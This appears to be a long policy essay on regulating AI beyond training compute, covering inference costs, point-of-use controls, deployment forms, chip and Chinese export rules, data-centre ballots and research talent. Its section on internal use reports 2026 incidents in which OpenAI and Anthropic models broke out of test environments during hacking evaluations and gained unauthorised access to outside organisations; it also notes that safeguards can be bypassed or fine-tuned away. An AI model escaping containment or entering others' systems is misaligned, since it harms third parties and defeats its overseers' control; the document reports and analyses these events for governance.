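The two versions largely agree on affordability. Wealthier users will get better answers, and OpenAI already charged ten times as much for access to the models that used the most inference. The first systems to match people at a job might cost more than the people do. If each copy of a model needs a hundred times more computation, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. Ord thinks high costs and fewer copies would soften the first effects of human-level AI and give governments and safety researchers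 time to study it. In a later essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, he asks whether agents are becoming more expensive as they take on longer tasks. Longer tasks also cost more when people do them, so a rising cost per task doesn't by itself make agents less competitive.

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) disputes how long the barrier will last. Ord argues that reinforcement learning mostly helps models make use of longer answers, so users must keep paying for the gains. Epoch AI replies that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls fast and that the data on reinforcement learning are thin. If the cost fell tenfold a year, for example, a $3 million run would cost $3,000 after three years.

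Wealth may also buy a smaller lead than Ord suggests. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points to sharply diminishing returns from using more inference compute to raise an agent's time horizon. This measure, from the evaluator METR, is the length of task an agent can complete, based on how long the task takes people. If returns diminish and prices fall, ordinary users will soon get most of the capability the richest can buy. So will attackers without much money, which means high costs can only delay misuse.

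### Controls at the point of use

If some capability appears only when a model runs, regulators could act at that point. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists twenty ways to do so and rates how close each is to practical use, based mainly on what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already offer their customers. It examines inference using the method from Ansari's study of hardware controls.

| Readiness | Monitoring | Verification | Enforcement |
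|---|---|---|---|
| Technology in commercial use (15) | Token counts; separate counts for reasoning and stored text; records of the region serving a request; account identity | Signed records of tool use; reports of capability tests; source citations; visible reasoning | Customer access controls; output filters; regional limits; rate limits; permissions for agents' actions; isolated environments for tools; suspension of access |
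| Two to three years away (2) | Classifying work by which parts of a model are active | Proof that a model ran inside secure hardware | None |
| Five to ten years of research (2) | None | Cryptographic proof that a particular model produced an output; hardware certificates for each output | None |
| Speculative (1) | Energy use per request | None | None |

Companies already sell the technology in the first row, but a regulator may not be able to rely on it as a control. Reports of capability tests, for example, depend on the developer's honesty, and a model's visible reasoning may not match the computation that produced its answer. The ratings also involve judgement. A second person rated seven of the twenty mechanisms and agreed with Ansari on five of them.

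Token counts and rate limits apply most directly to inference scaling. Anthropic limits customers on its lowest paid tier to 30,000 input tokens a minute and allows some on its top tier up to 10 million. Over 88 hours, a customer at the lower limit could submit about 158 million tokens, and one at the higher limit about 53 billion. A regulator could require closer checks on accounts that exceed a certain total, although a user might divide the work among several accounts.

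Ansari also asks which adversaries each control would stop. Thirteen of the twenty controls are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three are adequate against a user with the resources of a state. None is adequate against a state that runs models on its own computers. Anyone who downloads a model and runs it privately also escapes the controls that depend on a provider, and can fine-tune the model to remove safeguards added in training. The controls therefore work worst in the case that worries Ord, where an attacker needs a downloaded model for a single task. Ansari concludes that training thresholds remain useful for a first screening but can't govern what happens after training.

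### How far the trained model limits the gain

Defenders of training thresholds can reply that inference and scaffolds only bring out abilities that training has already produced. On this view, the most heavily trained models remain the most dangerous however people run them, so a training threshold still identifies the right models.

The experiments partly support this. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models reliably solved more of the tasks on every test where they made the comparison. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving at smaller budgets, while the later ones generally kept improving. In a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 levelled off at a low score and its newer Mythos Preview at a high one. Scaffolds can also help the stronger model more. On the harder questions, the most capable Anthropic model gained the most from a structured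 scaffold, contrary to Starace's prediction that more capable models would depend less on their scaffold. A larger budget may therefore widen the gap between a strong model and a weak one.

The trained model may limit how much extra inference can add, but training compute alone does not determine that limit. Some of the most capable models of 2026 fall below the US training compute threshold, and extra inference improves them too. The threshold therefore identifies the models worth watching only if training compute is a good guide to how capable models are before extra inference is added.

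A training compute threshold also fails when the concern is whether a model reaches a fixed level of ability. By Ord's rule of thumb, a model trained with 10^25 operations needs about 27 times more inference to match a model trained with 10^26, and one trained with 10^24 needs about 720 times more. The larger model would stay ahead if it received the same increase, so the threshold still ranks the models correctly. But the smaller model could still be dangerous if the extra inference makes it good enough to help with a serious attack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites evidence that well-allocated inference lets smaller models beat larger ones on difficult reasoning tasks, though it warns that the gains depend on the task and on how the system searches for and checks answers.

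The point at which extra inference compute stops improving a model's results can also change with the scaffold and tools. McFadyen and colleagues caution that weak gains in their experiments don't rule out larger ones with other scaffolds or tools. A scaffold may supply something the model lacks, such as a specialist database, or pass the hardest steps to a stronger model, and the limit then depends on the whole system. A developer may test a model thoroughly, find that extra inference adds little, and release it for anyone to download. If someone writes a scaffold a year later that makes the model more capable, the developer can't withdraw the copies people have already downloaded.

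## Deployment: where, for whom and at what scale a model runs

A company can train a model once and then run it in very different ways: for its own staff, for chosen customers, for anyone with an account, or as a file that anyone can download. The training total is the same in every case. The risk depends on who uses the model, how often, and what the developer can still do if something goes wrong. A simple product shows how much scale matters:

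Expected harm = number of uses × chance that a use causes harm × average harm when it does

Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million requests. A hundred engineers who each make 50 requests a day would run into this about once every 200 days. A hundred million people who each make ten requests a day would run into it a thousand times a day. The harm also depends on where the model runs and who uses it. Engineers may connect the model to their company's servers, where a single mistake can do more damage than a bad answer does to a typical member of the public.

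### Four forms of access

When a model runs on computers its developer controls, the developer can check who the users are, monitor their requests, limit their usage and switch the model off. The developer must also protect the weights, because a thief who copies them turns a closed model into a downloadable one.

| Form of access | Who can run the model | What the developer controls | Main weakness |
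|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Staff and the company's own software | Access, monitoring, usage limits, shutdown, security of the weights | Outsiders can't see whether the company uses these controls |
| Selected customers | Organisations the developer has vetted | The same, plus identity checks and contract terms | The developer depends on customers to supervise their own staff |
| Public interface | Anyone with an account, through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that lets other software send requests | Filters, monitoring, rate limits, suspension, withdrawal, security of the weights | Users can hide who they are or divide work among accounts |
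| Downloadable weights | Anyone with suitable hardware | Training and testing before release, and the decision to release | The developer can't monitor private copies or recall them |

A US dispute in June 2026 tested several of these controls. On June 12, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company had reportedly warned officials that researchers could bypass the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order also restricted internal use, since it covered Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone.

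Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners" on June 26, and Anthropic made Mythos 5 available to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department ended the licence requirement on June 30 (Digital Policy Alert, *Commerce Department terminated export controls*). The rules on who could use the models had changed three times in 18 days, although the models' training compute had stayed the same. Anthropic could withdraw the models quickly because it ran them itself, but it didn't know enough about its users to cut off only some of them. If it had published the weights, people who had already downloaded them could have kept using the models despite the order.

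### Internal use and the 2026 incidents

Many legal duties begin when a developer releases a model, but its staff may have used the model for months by then. For example, 10,000 copies of the model behind OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof were at work while it was still in training. Under California's SB 53, a developer "deploys" a model when it makes the model available to a third party, unless the access is mainly for developing or evaluating the model.

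In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review more than 141,000 of its own evaluation runs. The company found three incidents in which Claude models had reached the internet during tests of their hacking skills and gained unauthorised access to outside organisations (Chan, 2026, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*).

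Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, so a review of a few hundred runs would very probably have found nothing. Mexico Business News' *Anthropic Reveals Claude Breached Three Companies* dates the earliest to April, so Anthropic had missed it for about three months. A record of what a model did is of little use for containment if nobody reads it. Once the review began on July 23, Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations the same day and identified the three incidents by the next.

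The models in these tests kept their safety training but ran without the monitoring and classifiers (programs that detect misuse) that Anthropic adds when it makes a model generally available. A member of the public would have faced more safeguards than the testers did. Evaluators have a good reason to remove these added safeguards, because they want to know what the model can do without them. But safety then depends mostly on isolating the test environment, and in these cases the isolation failed.

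Developers don't always run that environment themselves. Irregular, a company that tests models for both laboratories, told OpenAI on July 29 about another incident. OpenAI reports that the testers had told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave the models access. A rule covering a developer's own computers could miss this kind of case.

### What SB 53 requires before release

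Although SB 53 uses a compute threshold, it also covers internal use. A large developer's published framework must address the risk that a model used internally gets around human oversight, as well as the security of unreleased model weights. The developer must also submit confidential summaries of the risks from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

Incident reports and whistleblower protection don't depend on release either, but the transparency report does, so the public may learn nothing about a particular model while only its developer uses it. Smaller frontier developers don't have to produce a framework or summaries, so little in the law applies to their internal use until a serious incident occurs. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would move testing to before internal use.

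The breaches in the summer of 2026 probably fall outside California's definition of a critical safety incident, which mostly requires a death, an injury or a catastrophe. The exception for models that deceive their developers probably doesn't apply, because Anthropic's models treated the outside systems as part of the exercise. An agent can therefore break into another company's computers without its developer having to report it to the state.

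*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, lists unauthorised access to outside databases among the dangers that have become real since SB 53 passed. It concludes that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. A broader definition of an incident would help, and wouldn't require changing the compute threshold.

### The European inquiries and the research exemption

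The European Commission was the first regulator to test its powers on these incidents. Its AI Office, which has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2, 2026, asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October. Constantin (2026) writes in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, citing Euronews, that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily but the office found them insufficient. The requests dealt with how a company runs a model. The EU's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said they concerned security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

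By early December the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc, citing Bloomberg, reports that formal investigations could open that month or in January, and that the Commission also wants to know whether the breaches affected any organisations based in the EU. Companies that break the rules may have to pay up to 3 percent of their yearly sales.

However, the Commission may not have the power to act. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) says it is unclear whether the AI Act covers models that escape a testing environment. Article 2 of the Act excludes research, testing and development work on a model before its provider puts it on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exclusion covers the incidents because both companies were running tests, but Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal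 research.

The text of the Act gives the Commission some support. Article 55 requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks from a model's development, as well as its sale and use. That duty would have little effect if everything before release were exempt. The exclusion also ends once a model is on the market, so it is harder to apply to a test of a released model. Under Article 2, the exclusion does not extend to testing in real-world conditions either, but this argument is weaker because the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, and these agents got out by mistake.

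The answer may therefore differ by model. Anthropic's three incidents involved Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Mythos 5 and an internal research model. The exemption fits the research model best, provided Anthropic never offered it to customers. If that reading prevails, European law will regulate models least at the stage when they run with the fewest safeguards.

### Chips for training and for serving

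Chip export controls are an input-based policy that does reach deployment, because a company needs advanced chips to serve a model to users as well as to train it. The 16,384 Nvidia H100s that Meta used for its largest Llama 3 model give an idea of the scale. If they achieve 20 percent of their peak speed while serving a model with 100 billion active parameters, they can generate:

(16,384 × 10^15 × 0.2) / (2 × 10^11) ≈ 1.6 × 10^7 tokens per second

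A developer whose chips generate 16.5 million tokens a second can serve about 330,000 people at once, at 50 tokens a second each. A developer with half the chips can serve half as many people, unless it offers them a smaller model. It also has to divide its chips between serving its current model and training the next one.

Serving depends on more than arithmetic speed, though. To write each token, a chip must read the model's active parameters from memory, and for a single answer this usually sets the limit:

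Tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth / size of the active parameters

Nvidia's H200 calculates at the same speed as the H100, but it reads memory at 4.8 terabytes a second instead of 3.35. For a model with 70 gigabytes of active parameters, this raises the memory limit on generation speed from about 48 tokens a second to 69. A rule that counted only operations per second would treat the two chips as equal. *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, from the think tank IST, reports that in January 2026 American licensing reopened a way for Nvidia to sell H200s to China. The memory figures suggest that those sales help Chinese companies more with running models than with training them.

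Chip controls also leave gaps for chips used abroad and chips already bought. A company can rent chips in another country through the cloud, a practice Congress has considered restricting. Chinese companies may also have obtained advanced chips through subsidiaries abroad. In June 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance against buying through subsidiaries, but it concerns future purchases, and existing data centres can keep running, according to The Business Standard's *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?*. The controls can therefore slow a service's growth without taking away the chips it already has. They also do little about someone who has downloaded a model and needs only a few answers, since that takes very few chips.

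### China's draft export list

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as part of a wider list of 40. Consultation closed on November 15, and until the final rules take effect, exporters must register certain transfers in advance. The draft attaches a rule about deployment to a trigger that is partly about inputs. According to 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, a Chinese magazine article, the core technology of a large model needs a licence if it meets any one of three tests:

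- its training took at least 10^26 operations,
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters, or
- it ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The draft also restricts models trained on data that China classes as "important" and bans the export of models trained on "core" data. It sets thresholds for AI agents that are unrelated to training, such as the ability to coordinate at least 60 agents at once or use at least 200 outside tools. These thresholds come closer to measuring a scaffold than anything in the American state laws does.

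China's commerce ministry considers a company to be exporting if restricted technology moves from inside China to another country. According to the ministry's answers, which 第一财经's *商务部：对于纳入限制类的人工智能技术开展海外本地化部署 属于技术出口管理范围* (2026) printed in full, installing a restricted model on computers abroad counts as exporting. Letting foreigners use the model through a website, app or API doesn't count, and neither does a light version that runs on a user's own device. Licensing is easier where the ministry sees less risk, for example when a Chinese company runs the model in its own cloud overseas.

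In June the American government had drawn the line in a different place.

| Form of access | US order to Anthropic (June 12 to 30, 2026) | China's draft list (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners use the model remotely | Licence required | Not covered |
| The company installs a copy abroad | Licence required | Covered, with easier licensing for some cases |
| The weights are already public | Not at issue, because Anthropic kept its weights private | Not covered |

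The American order followed a worry about what people could do with the models, which they can do through remote use. But Mayer Brown points out that the Commerce Department had taken the opposite view of remote software in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and that a bill in Congress would give it the power the order assumed it already had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on those grounds, among others. Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) also describes the order as stretching laws on technology transfers to cover mere use.

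China's ministry also names misuse as a concern, in particular AI that can write and modify malicious software. Excluding remote access from the export controls is consistent with that concern, since the provider can still monitor users and cut them off. Excluding public weights is harder to justify on the same grounds, because anyone abroad can download them and run the model without supervision. According to Rong, DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks in the world's top ten and would need a licence if DeepSeek had not already published its weights. By contrast, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 is a closed model above the parameter threshold, so installing it for even one foreign customer would count as an export.

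The exemption partly reflects the fact that no export rule can recall a file people have already downloaded. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that new open-source releases would also get simplified licensing. These choices make more sense if China mainly wants to keep ownership of its unpublished technology. The magazine article traces the draft partly to Manus, a Chinese AI agent company that moved to Singapore and agreed to sell itself to Meta. Chinese regulators blocked the deal in April 2026.

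### Electricity and building permits

Chips need buildings and power, which might also count as compute. American voters have begun to limit both. On November 3, 2026, they decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres in ten states. Some of the measures favoured development, although CNBC, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), described all 41 as proposed restrictions. According to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), voters approved 27 measures that limited or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have supported them. The one exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement.

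Several of the measures set their own numerical thresholds. Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on any development that would use more than 50 acres of land, 20 megawatts of electricity or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Four other Ohio towns banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). Voters worried about water, electricity, land and noise, and a data centre raises these concerns whether it trains a frontier model or stores photographs.

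A 25-megawatt limit still allows a lot of AI. If each H100 draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, the 16,384 chips Meta used to train the largest Llama 3 need about 23 megawatts, so a data centre just small enough for those Ohio towns could have trained it. Running at 40 percent of peak speed, the same chips could pass the American threshold of 10^26 operations in about six months. Companies can also build in the next county or connect several smaller sites.

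Electricity and permits belong under compute in a description of what AI development needs. If enough places refuse data centres, companies will have less capacity to train and run models, and prices may rise. But electricity and permits are poor tools for AI safety policy, because a town can't choose which models a data centre runs or who uses them, and a shortage of capacity would affect a hospital's model as much as a dangerous one.

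### Rules triggered by use

Other laws regulate AI systems according to the decisions they are used to make. Colorado enacted SB 24-205 in 2024, and the legislature later postponed its start. The law covered systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, "consequential decisions" about people, including decisions on jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It had no compute threshold. It could cover a simple program that ranks job applicants, but would not cover a frontier model that only helps people write emails.

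The 2024 text divided duties between the developer and the "deployer", the business that uses the system. Developers had to tell deployers about the system's limits and its known risks of discrimination. Deployers had to assess the system's impact, tell people when they were using it, and offer those it harmed a way to appeal, with review by a person where feasible. This division suits general-purpose models, whose developers often can't know that an employer is using one to sort applicants. It also still works as training becomes more efficient, since a loan decision matters just as much if the model behind it took a tenth of the compute to train.

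A rule triggered by how a model is used covers only the uses that legislators thought to list. A rule for businesses that make decisions about consumers, such as whether to approve a loan, doesn't cover an agent that breaks out of a test or a person who asks a model for help with a cyberattack. The EU's AI Act therefore regulates by both use and compute. It covers listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, regardless of how much compute went into the model, and adds separate duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. A bank that builds a credit-scoring system on a very large model can fall under the first set of rules while the model's developer falls under the second.

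## Talent and research know-how

Rules about use apply to models that already exist, but researchers matter earlier because they determine how well a company turns data and chips into its next model. Buchanan treated talent as the source of algorithms, while Imbrie and colleagues listed the workforce separately as an "enabler". In *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (Carnegie Endowment, September 2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang call talent "a quantifiable input".

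Whether talent is a fourth input depends on what the inputs are supposed to produce. It helps to separate what determines one model's ability from what improves the next one:

Ability of a model = f(data, algorithms, compute)

Yearly improvement in algorithms = g(research labour, compute for experiments)

Nobody knows the exact form of f or g, but researchers appear only in the second line. If everyone who trained a model resigned, the model would work as well as before, so adding talent to the first line would count the team's contribution twice. The next model would be worse, because all three inputs depend on researchers, who design the algorithms, choose the data and keep thousands of chips working together for weeks. *Strengthening the U.S. AI Workforce* (Zwetsloot, Heston and Arnold, 2019) points out that a successful team needs experts in computing infrastructure and data management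 as well as machine learning.

Researchers can also save compute. If a company spends $1 billion a year on chips, someone who finds a way to get the same results with 5 percent less computation saves it $50 million a year.

A 2022 CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers suggests that talent limits more projects than compute does. More respondents named talent than compute as important to a project's success, and more would have spent extra money on talent than on compute. But according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, 59 percent thought compute had driven most of the past decade's progress, and 40 percent expected it to drive the next decade's. CSET warned that researchers may overrate their own importance. Those who used the most compute worried most about getting enough, so the survey probably understates how much compute matters at the largest laboratories.

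### Know-how that moves with people

Much of what a laboratory knows about training models never appears in a paper. Researchers call this knowledge the "recipe", according to *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. The recipe includes the size of the model, the mix of data, the order of the training stages and many small tricks. Teams learn it largely by running experiments that fail, and one full experiment on a large model can cost tens of millions of yuan. A headhunter quoted in the article estimates that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pre-training project. Recruiters benefit when talent seems scarce, so the estimate may be too low.

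A company can obtain a competitor's recipe by hiring someone who knows it. In 2024 ByteDance hired Zhou Chang, who had led pre-training at Alibaba for models that handle images and video as well as text. According to the article, Zhou brought about a quick advance there that led to ByteDance's video model, Seedance. Some candidates reveal their team's methods even earlier, during job interviews.

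Researchers often move between AI laboratories. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) reports that nearly 70 specialists left Seed, ByteDance's model-building unit, within a year, and that about 30 of them went to Tencent. KrASIA reported that Tencent also hired Yao Shunyu, a leading OpenAI researcher. A laboratory with better methods may therefore lose its lead when researchers leave, even if it publishes nothing.

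The American state laws require large developers to say how they protect model weights from theft. That duty doesn't cover know-how, which a researcher who changes jobs can take along without copying a file.

### Where leading researchers study and work

Ma and Yang studied more than 10,000 researchers with papers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, one of the field's most selective. They treated the country of a researcher's first degree as their country of origin, and compared the results with an earlier study of the 2022 conference.

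| Share of researchers | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Working in the United States | 46% | 34% |
| Working in China | 27% | 41% |
| With a first degree from China | 46% | 57% |
| With a first degree from China who work there | 57% | 69% |

The United States relies far more than China on researchers who studied abroad. In 2025, 57 percent of the leading researchers in the sample had Chinese first degrees, and 69 percent of those worked in China. That group made up 39 percent of the sample, and everyone working in China made up 41 percent, so nearly all of China's leading researchers had studied there first. Only 13 percent of the sample had American first degrees, and 89 percent of those worked in the United States. They made up about 12 percent of the sample, while everyone working in the United States made up 34 percent, so about two thirds of America's leading researchers had taken their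 first degrees abroad. Immigration policy therefore matters far more to the United States than to China.

Other counts give slightly lower figures for China. An analysis by The Economist, described in City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* (2026), put 37 percent of top researchers there. All such counts are incomplete. Zwetsloot and colleagues warned that conference papers undercount company researchers, who have less reason to publish. A laboratory that keeps its methods secret can employ many of the field's best researchers and hardly appear in the data.

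Two studies of individual careers seem to conflict on whether Chinese researchers stay in America. Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, followed 100 of these researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019. Six years later, 87 were still at American institutions and ten had left for Chinese ones. Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston traced the careers of people who wrote DeepSeek's main papers. In their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, 70 percent of those who had moved between countries ended up in China.

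The difference comes mostly from how they chose their samples. Sheehan and Zhuang started with people in America, while Zegart and Johnston started with a Chinese company's contributors, who were always likely to live in China. The first study is the better guide to how many stay, and the second shows how much a company can gain from the few who return.

A few returnees can matter a great deal. One of Sheehan and Zhuang's ten, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to China to found Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models. Many American start-ups now build on Kimi and other Chinese models that anyone can download.

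DeepSeek also shows that a frontier laboratory can rely mainly on people who never left China. Its seven main papers have 356 authors. Of the 271 whose affiliations are known, 145 (53.5 percent) have worked only at Chinese institutions, including ten of the 31 people who appear on every paper. The 80 with an American affiliation are the most cited group. Training abroad may have helped them, but foreign universities also tend to admit people who were already strong. Stanford HAI observed that public debate about DeepSeek's early models focused more on data and computing power than on the people who built them.

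### What companies pay

The largest reported offers are the least certain. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) repeats newspaper reports that Meta agreed to pay Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, $250 million over four years. Meta's offer to Andrew Tulloch was reportedly worth up to $1.5 billion over at least six years, but Meta called that report "inaccurate and ridiculous". Such packages consist largely of stock, so their value depends on the share price.

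Company-wide averages are more reliable. OpenAI's stock awards averaged $1.5 million per employee in 2025, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Fortune (2026). *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) reports that the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing puts employee compensation at $1.7 billion for the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 a month per employee. That is nearly $1.3 million a year, averaged across all staff, including those who do no research. In China, ChinaTechNews gives the top package as 20 million yuan ($2.8 million) a year, while 华尔街见闻 says a handful of people at each company earn more than 100 million yuan.

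Staff still cost much less than compute. At the third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends about $6.8 billion a year on staff. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's commitments to buy compute at roughly $800 billion. Even if Anthropic spread that over ten years, it would pay about twelve times as much for compute as for staff.

Huxiu (2026), a Chinese business site, argues that companies bid for researchers partly according to what they would lose if a rival hired the same person, so high pay doesn't prove an equally high contribution. High pay also doesn't ensure that people stay. By the figures Huxiu cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. The same data put the median tenure of Anthropic's researchers at 0.8 years, but this mainly reflects rapid hiring. If a research staff grows by 150 percent in a year, at least 60 percent of its members joined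 during that year, so the median tenure is below one year even if nobody leaves.

### Visas, education and research funding

Governments can change the supply of researchers, but they do it almost entirely through laws that aren't about AI.

| Lever | Area of law | How soon it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visas and limits on entry | Immigration | Months | Affects only people who want to move |
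| Schools and degree programmes | Education | A decade or more | Needs teachers, whom companies also want to hire |
| Research grants | Science budgets | Years | Graduates may take what they learned abroad |
| Security screening and prosecution | Immigration and criminal law | Immediately | Can drive away people who pose no risk |
| Limits on who may work with a technology | Export control | Immediately | Can disrupt a company's own research |

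The United States relies heavily on foreign researchers. Zwetsloot and colleagues found that 59 percent of computer scientists with doctorates working there were born abroad, and that 62 percent of doctoral students in computing fields in 2017 were temporary residents. They recommended easier immigration in the short term and education and research funding in the long term. Universities expand slowly. At Berkeley, for example, applications to one doctoral programme rose from 341 in 2008 to more than 2,500 in 2017, but the entering class grew only from 10 to 38.

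In 2020, President Trump suspended entry for certain Chinese graduate students and researchers. In a Washington Post article, which the Chinese site ifeng (2026) summarised in November, Ma urged the government to repeal that order. Ma and Yang think the restriction and better jobs at home are both reasons why more Chinese researchers now stay in China, but their data can't separate the two effects. If jobs explain most of the change, repealing the order would bring fewer researchers to the United States than Ma hopes.

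Security screening is useful because the wrong hire can pass on valuable know-how, but it can also be counterproductive. Sheehan and Zhuang describe visa delays, searches of researchers' devices at the border, and prosecutions that later collapsed. In a 2021 survey of university researchers who identified as Chinese, 42 percent felt that the US government had racially profiled them. Zwetsloot and colleagues recommended narrow measures against the transfer of know-how because broad ones would worsen the shortage of researchers.

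Export law can also limit employment. The June 2026 order to Anthropic was a rule about technology, but it covered the company's foreign staff and so restricted who could do research there.

Micah Musser, the lead author of CSET's survey, thinks policymakers neglect talent because it requires policies that are politically charged or slow to work, unlike buying chips or blocking their sale. Musser was writing about research in general, but Johnston and Zegart make a similar complaint about competition with China in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*. They say American policy has concentrated on computing and export controls. Visas, however, would have had little effect on the half of DeepSeek's authors who never worked abroad.

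The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois don't cover the supply of researchers, and it isn't among the EU AI Act's criteria for deciding which models pose systemic risk. This omission is reasonable for safety law, because a visa officer can't tell whether an applicant will make models safer or more dangerous, and many researchers do both. A country that wants to lead in AI has a stronger reason to care about the supply of researchers, because its rivals can't employ the ones it attracts.

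### Staff as a check on developers

Researchers who are hard to replace have some power over their employers. They also know things that outsiders don't, which is why California and Illinois protect safety staff who report serious risks.

Staff can also act together. On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They appealed to the government because a company that slows down alone may fall behind. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as showing that Anthropic takes the same view, and would accept outside evaluators on its own but leave the rest of such a plan to the whole industry.

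Others have resigned. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81*. He said neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly, and public attention to the risk rose sharply. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", according to *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* in Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it is strengthening its controls and slows down when needed.

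Employees who resign to hold a company to account alert the public once, but they are no longer there to notice the next problem. On October 8 the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio nevertheless urged safety-minded staff to leave, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. The case for leaving is strongest if staff have little influence and their work mainly helps the company move faster. If their objections change decisions, a mass departure would leave those decisions to people who worry less about safety. High pay complicates both choices, since staff who hold a lot of stock lose money if their warnings hurt the company.

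Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) creates a class of shares that gives employees other than the founders votes on certain limited matters. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake, generally appoints most of the board, but Mowshowitz notes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees could therefore use their votes to restrain the company's leaders or to help the founders overrule the trust.

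### If AI does the research

Talent would matter less if AI could do researchers' work, and the leading companies are trying to build AI that can. Mowshowitz describes "closing the loop", in which AI improves its successors, as the core of Anthropic's business plan.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88 percent of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company's index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and it found no significant speed-up. It attributed one unusually good model to more compute and investment in the organisation.

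A simple formula shows why automating part of the work may change little at first. Let h be the share of working time that still depends on people, and suppose AI does the rest s times faster:

Speed-up = 1 / (h + (1 − h) / s)

If h, the human share of research time, is 0.88, research becomes at most 1.14 times faster, even if AI does its part instantly. If h falls to 0.5, the limit is 2, and at 0.1 it is 10. Progress could therefore look steady for years and then accelerate quickly as the last human tasks disappear. DeepMind's 88 percent is a share of code changes, though, not of time. Steering a change takes less time than writing one, so DeepMind's true h may already be well below 0.88.

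Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, soon sounded more confident. In an interview published on November 29, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in DeepMind's recent gains, according to The News International. His remark is weaker evidence than an internal measurement, but both could be right if AI's contribution grew over the autumn, or if AI helped sustain the usual rate of progress without raising it.

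AI has already outperformed people on some well-defined research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic, August 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten failures, such as deception and flattery, in small open models. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. Each failure had a reliable numerical measure, so the agents could turn computation into results by trying a method, checking the score and trying again. Reliable checks make the same approach possible for mathematical proofs.

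Choosing what to study offers no such check, and models do worse at it. In *TASTE* (August 2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked models to pick the better safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and a third scored below it. These results suggest that people with good research judgement may become more valuable for a time, while those who mainly carry out other people's plans become easier to replace.

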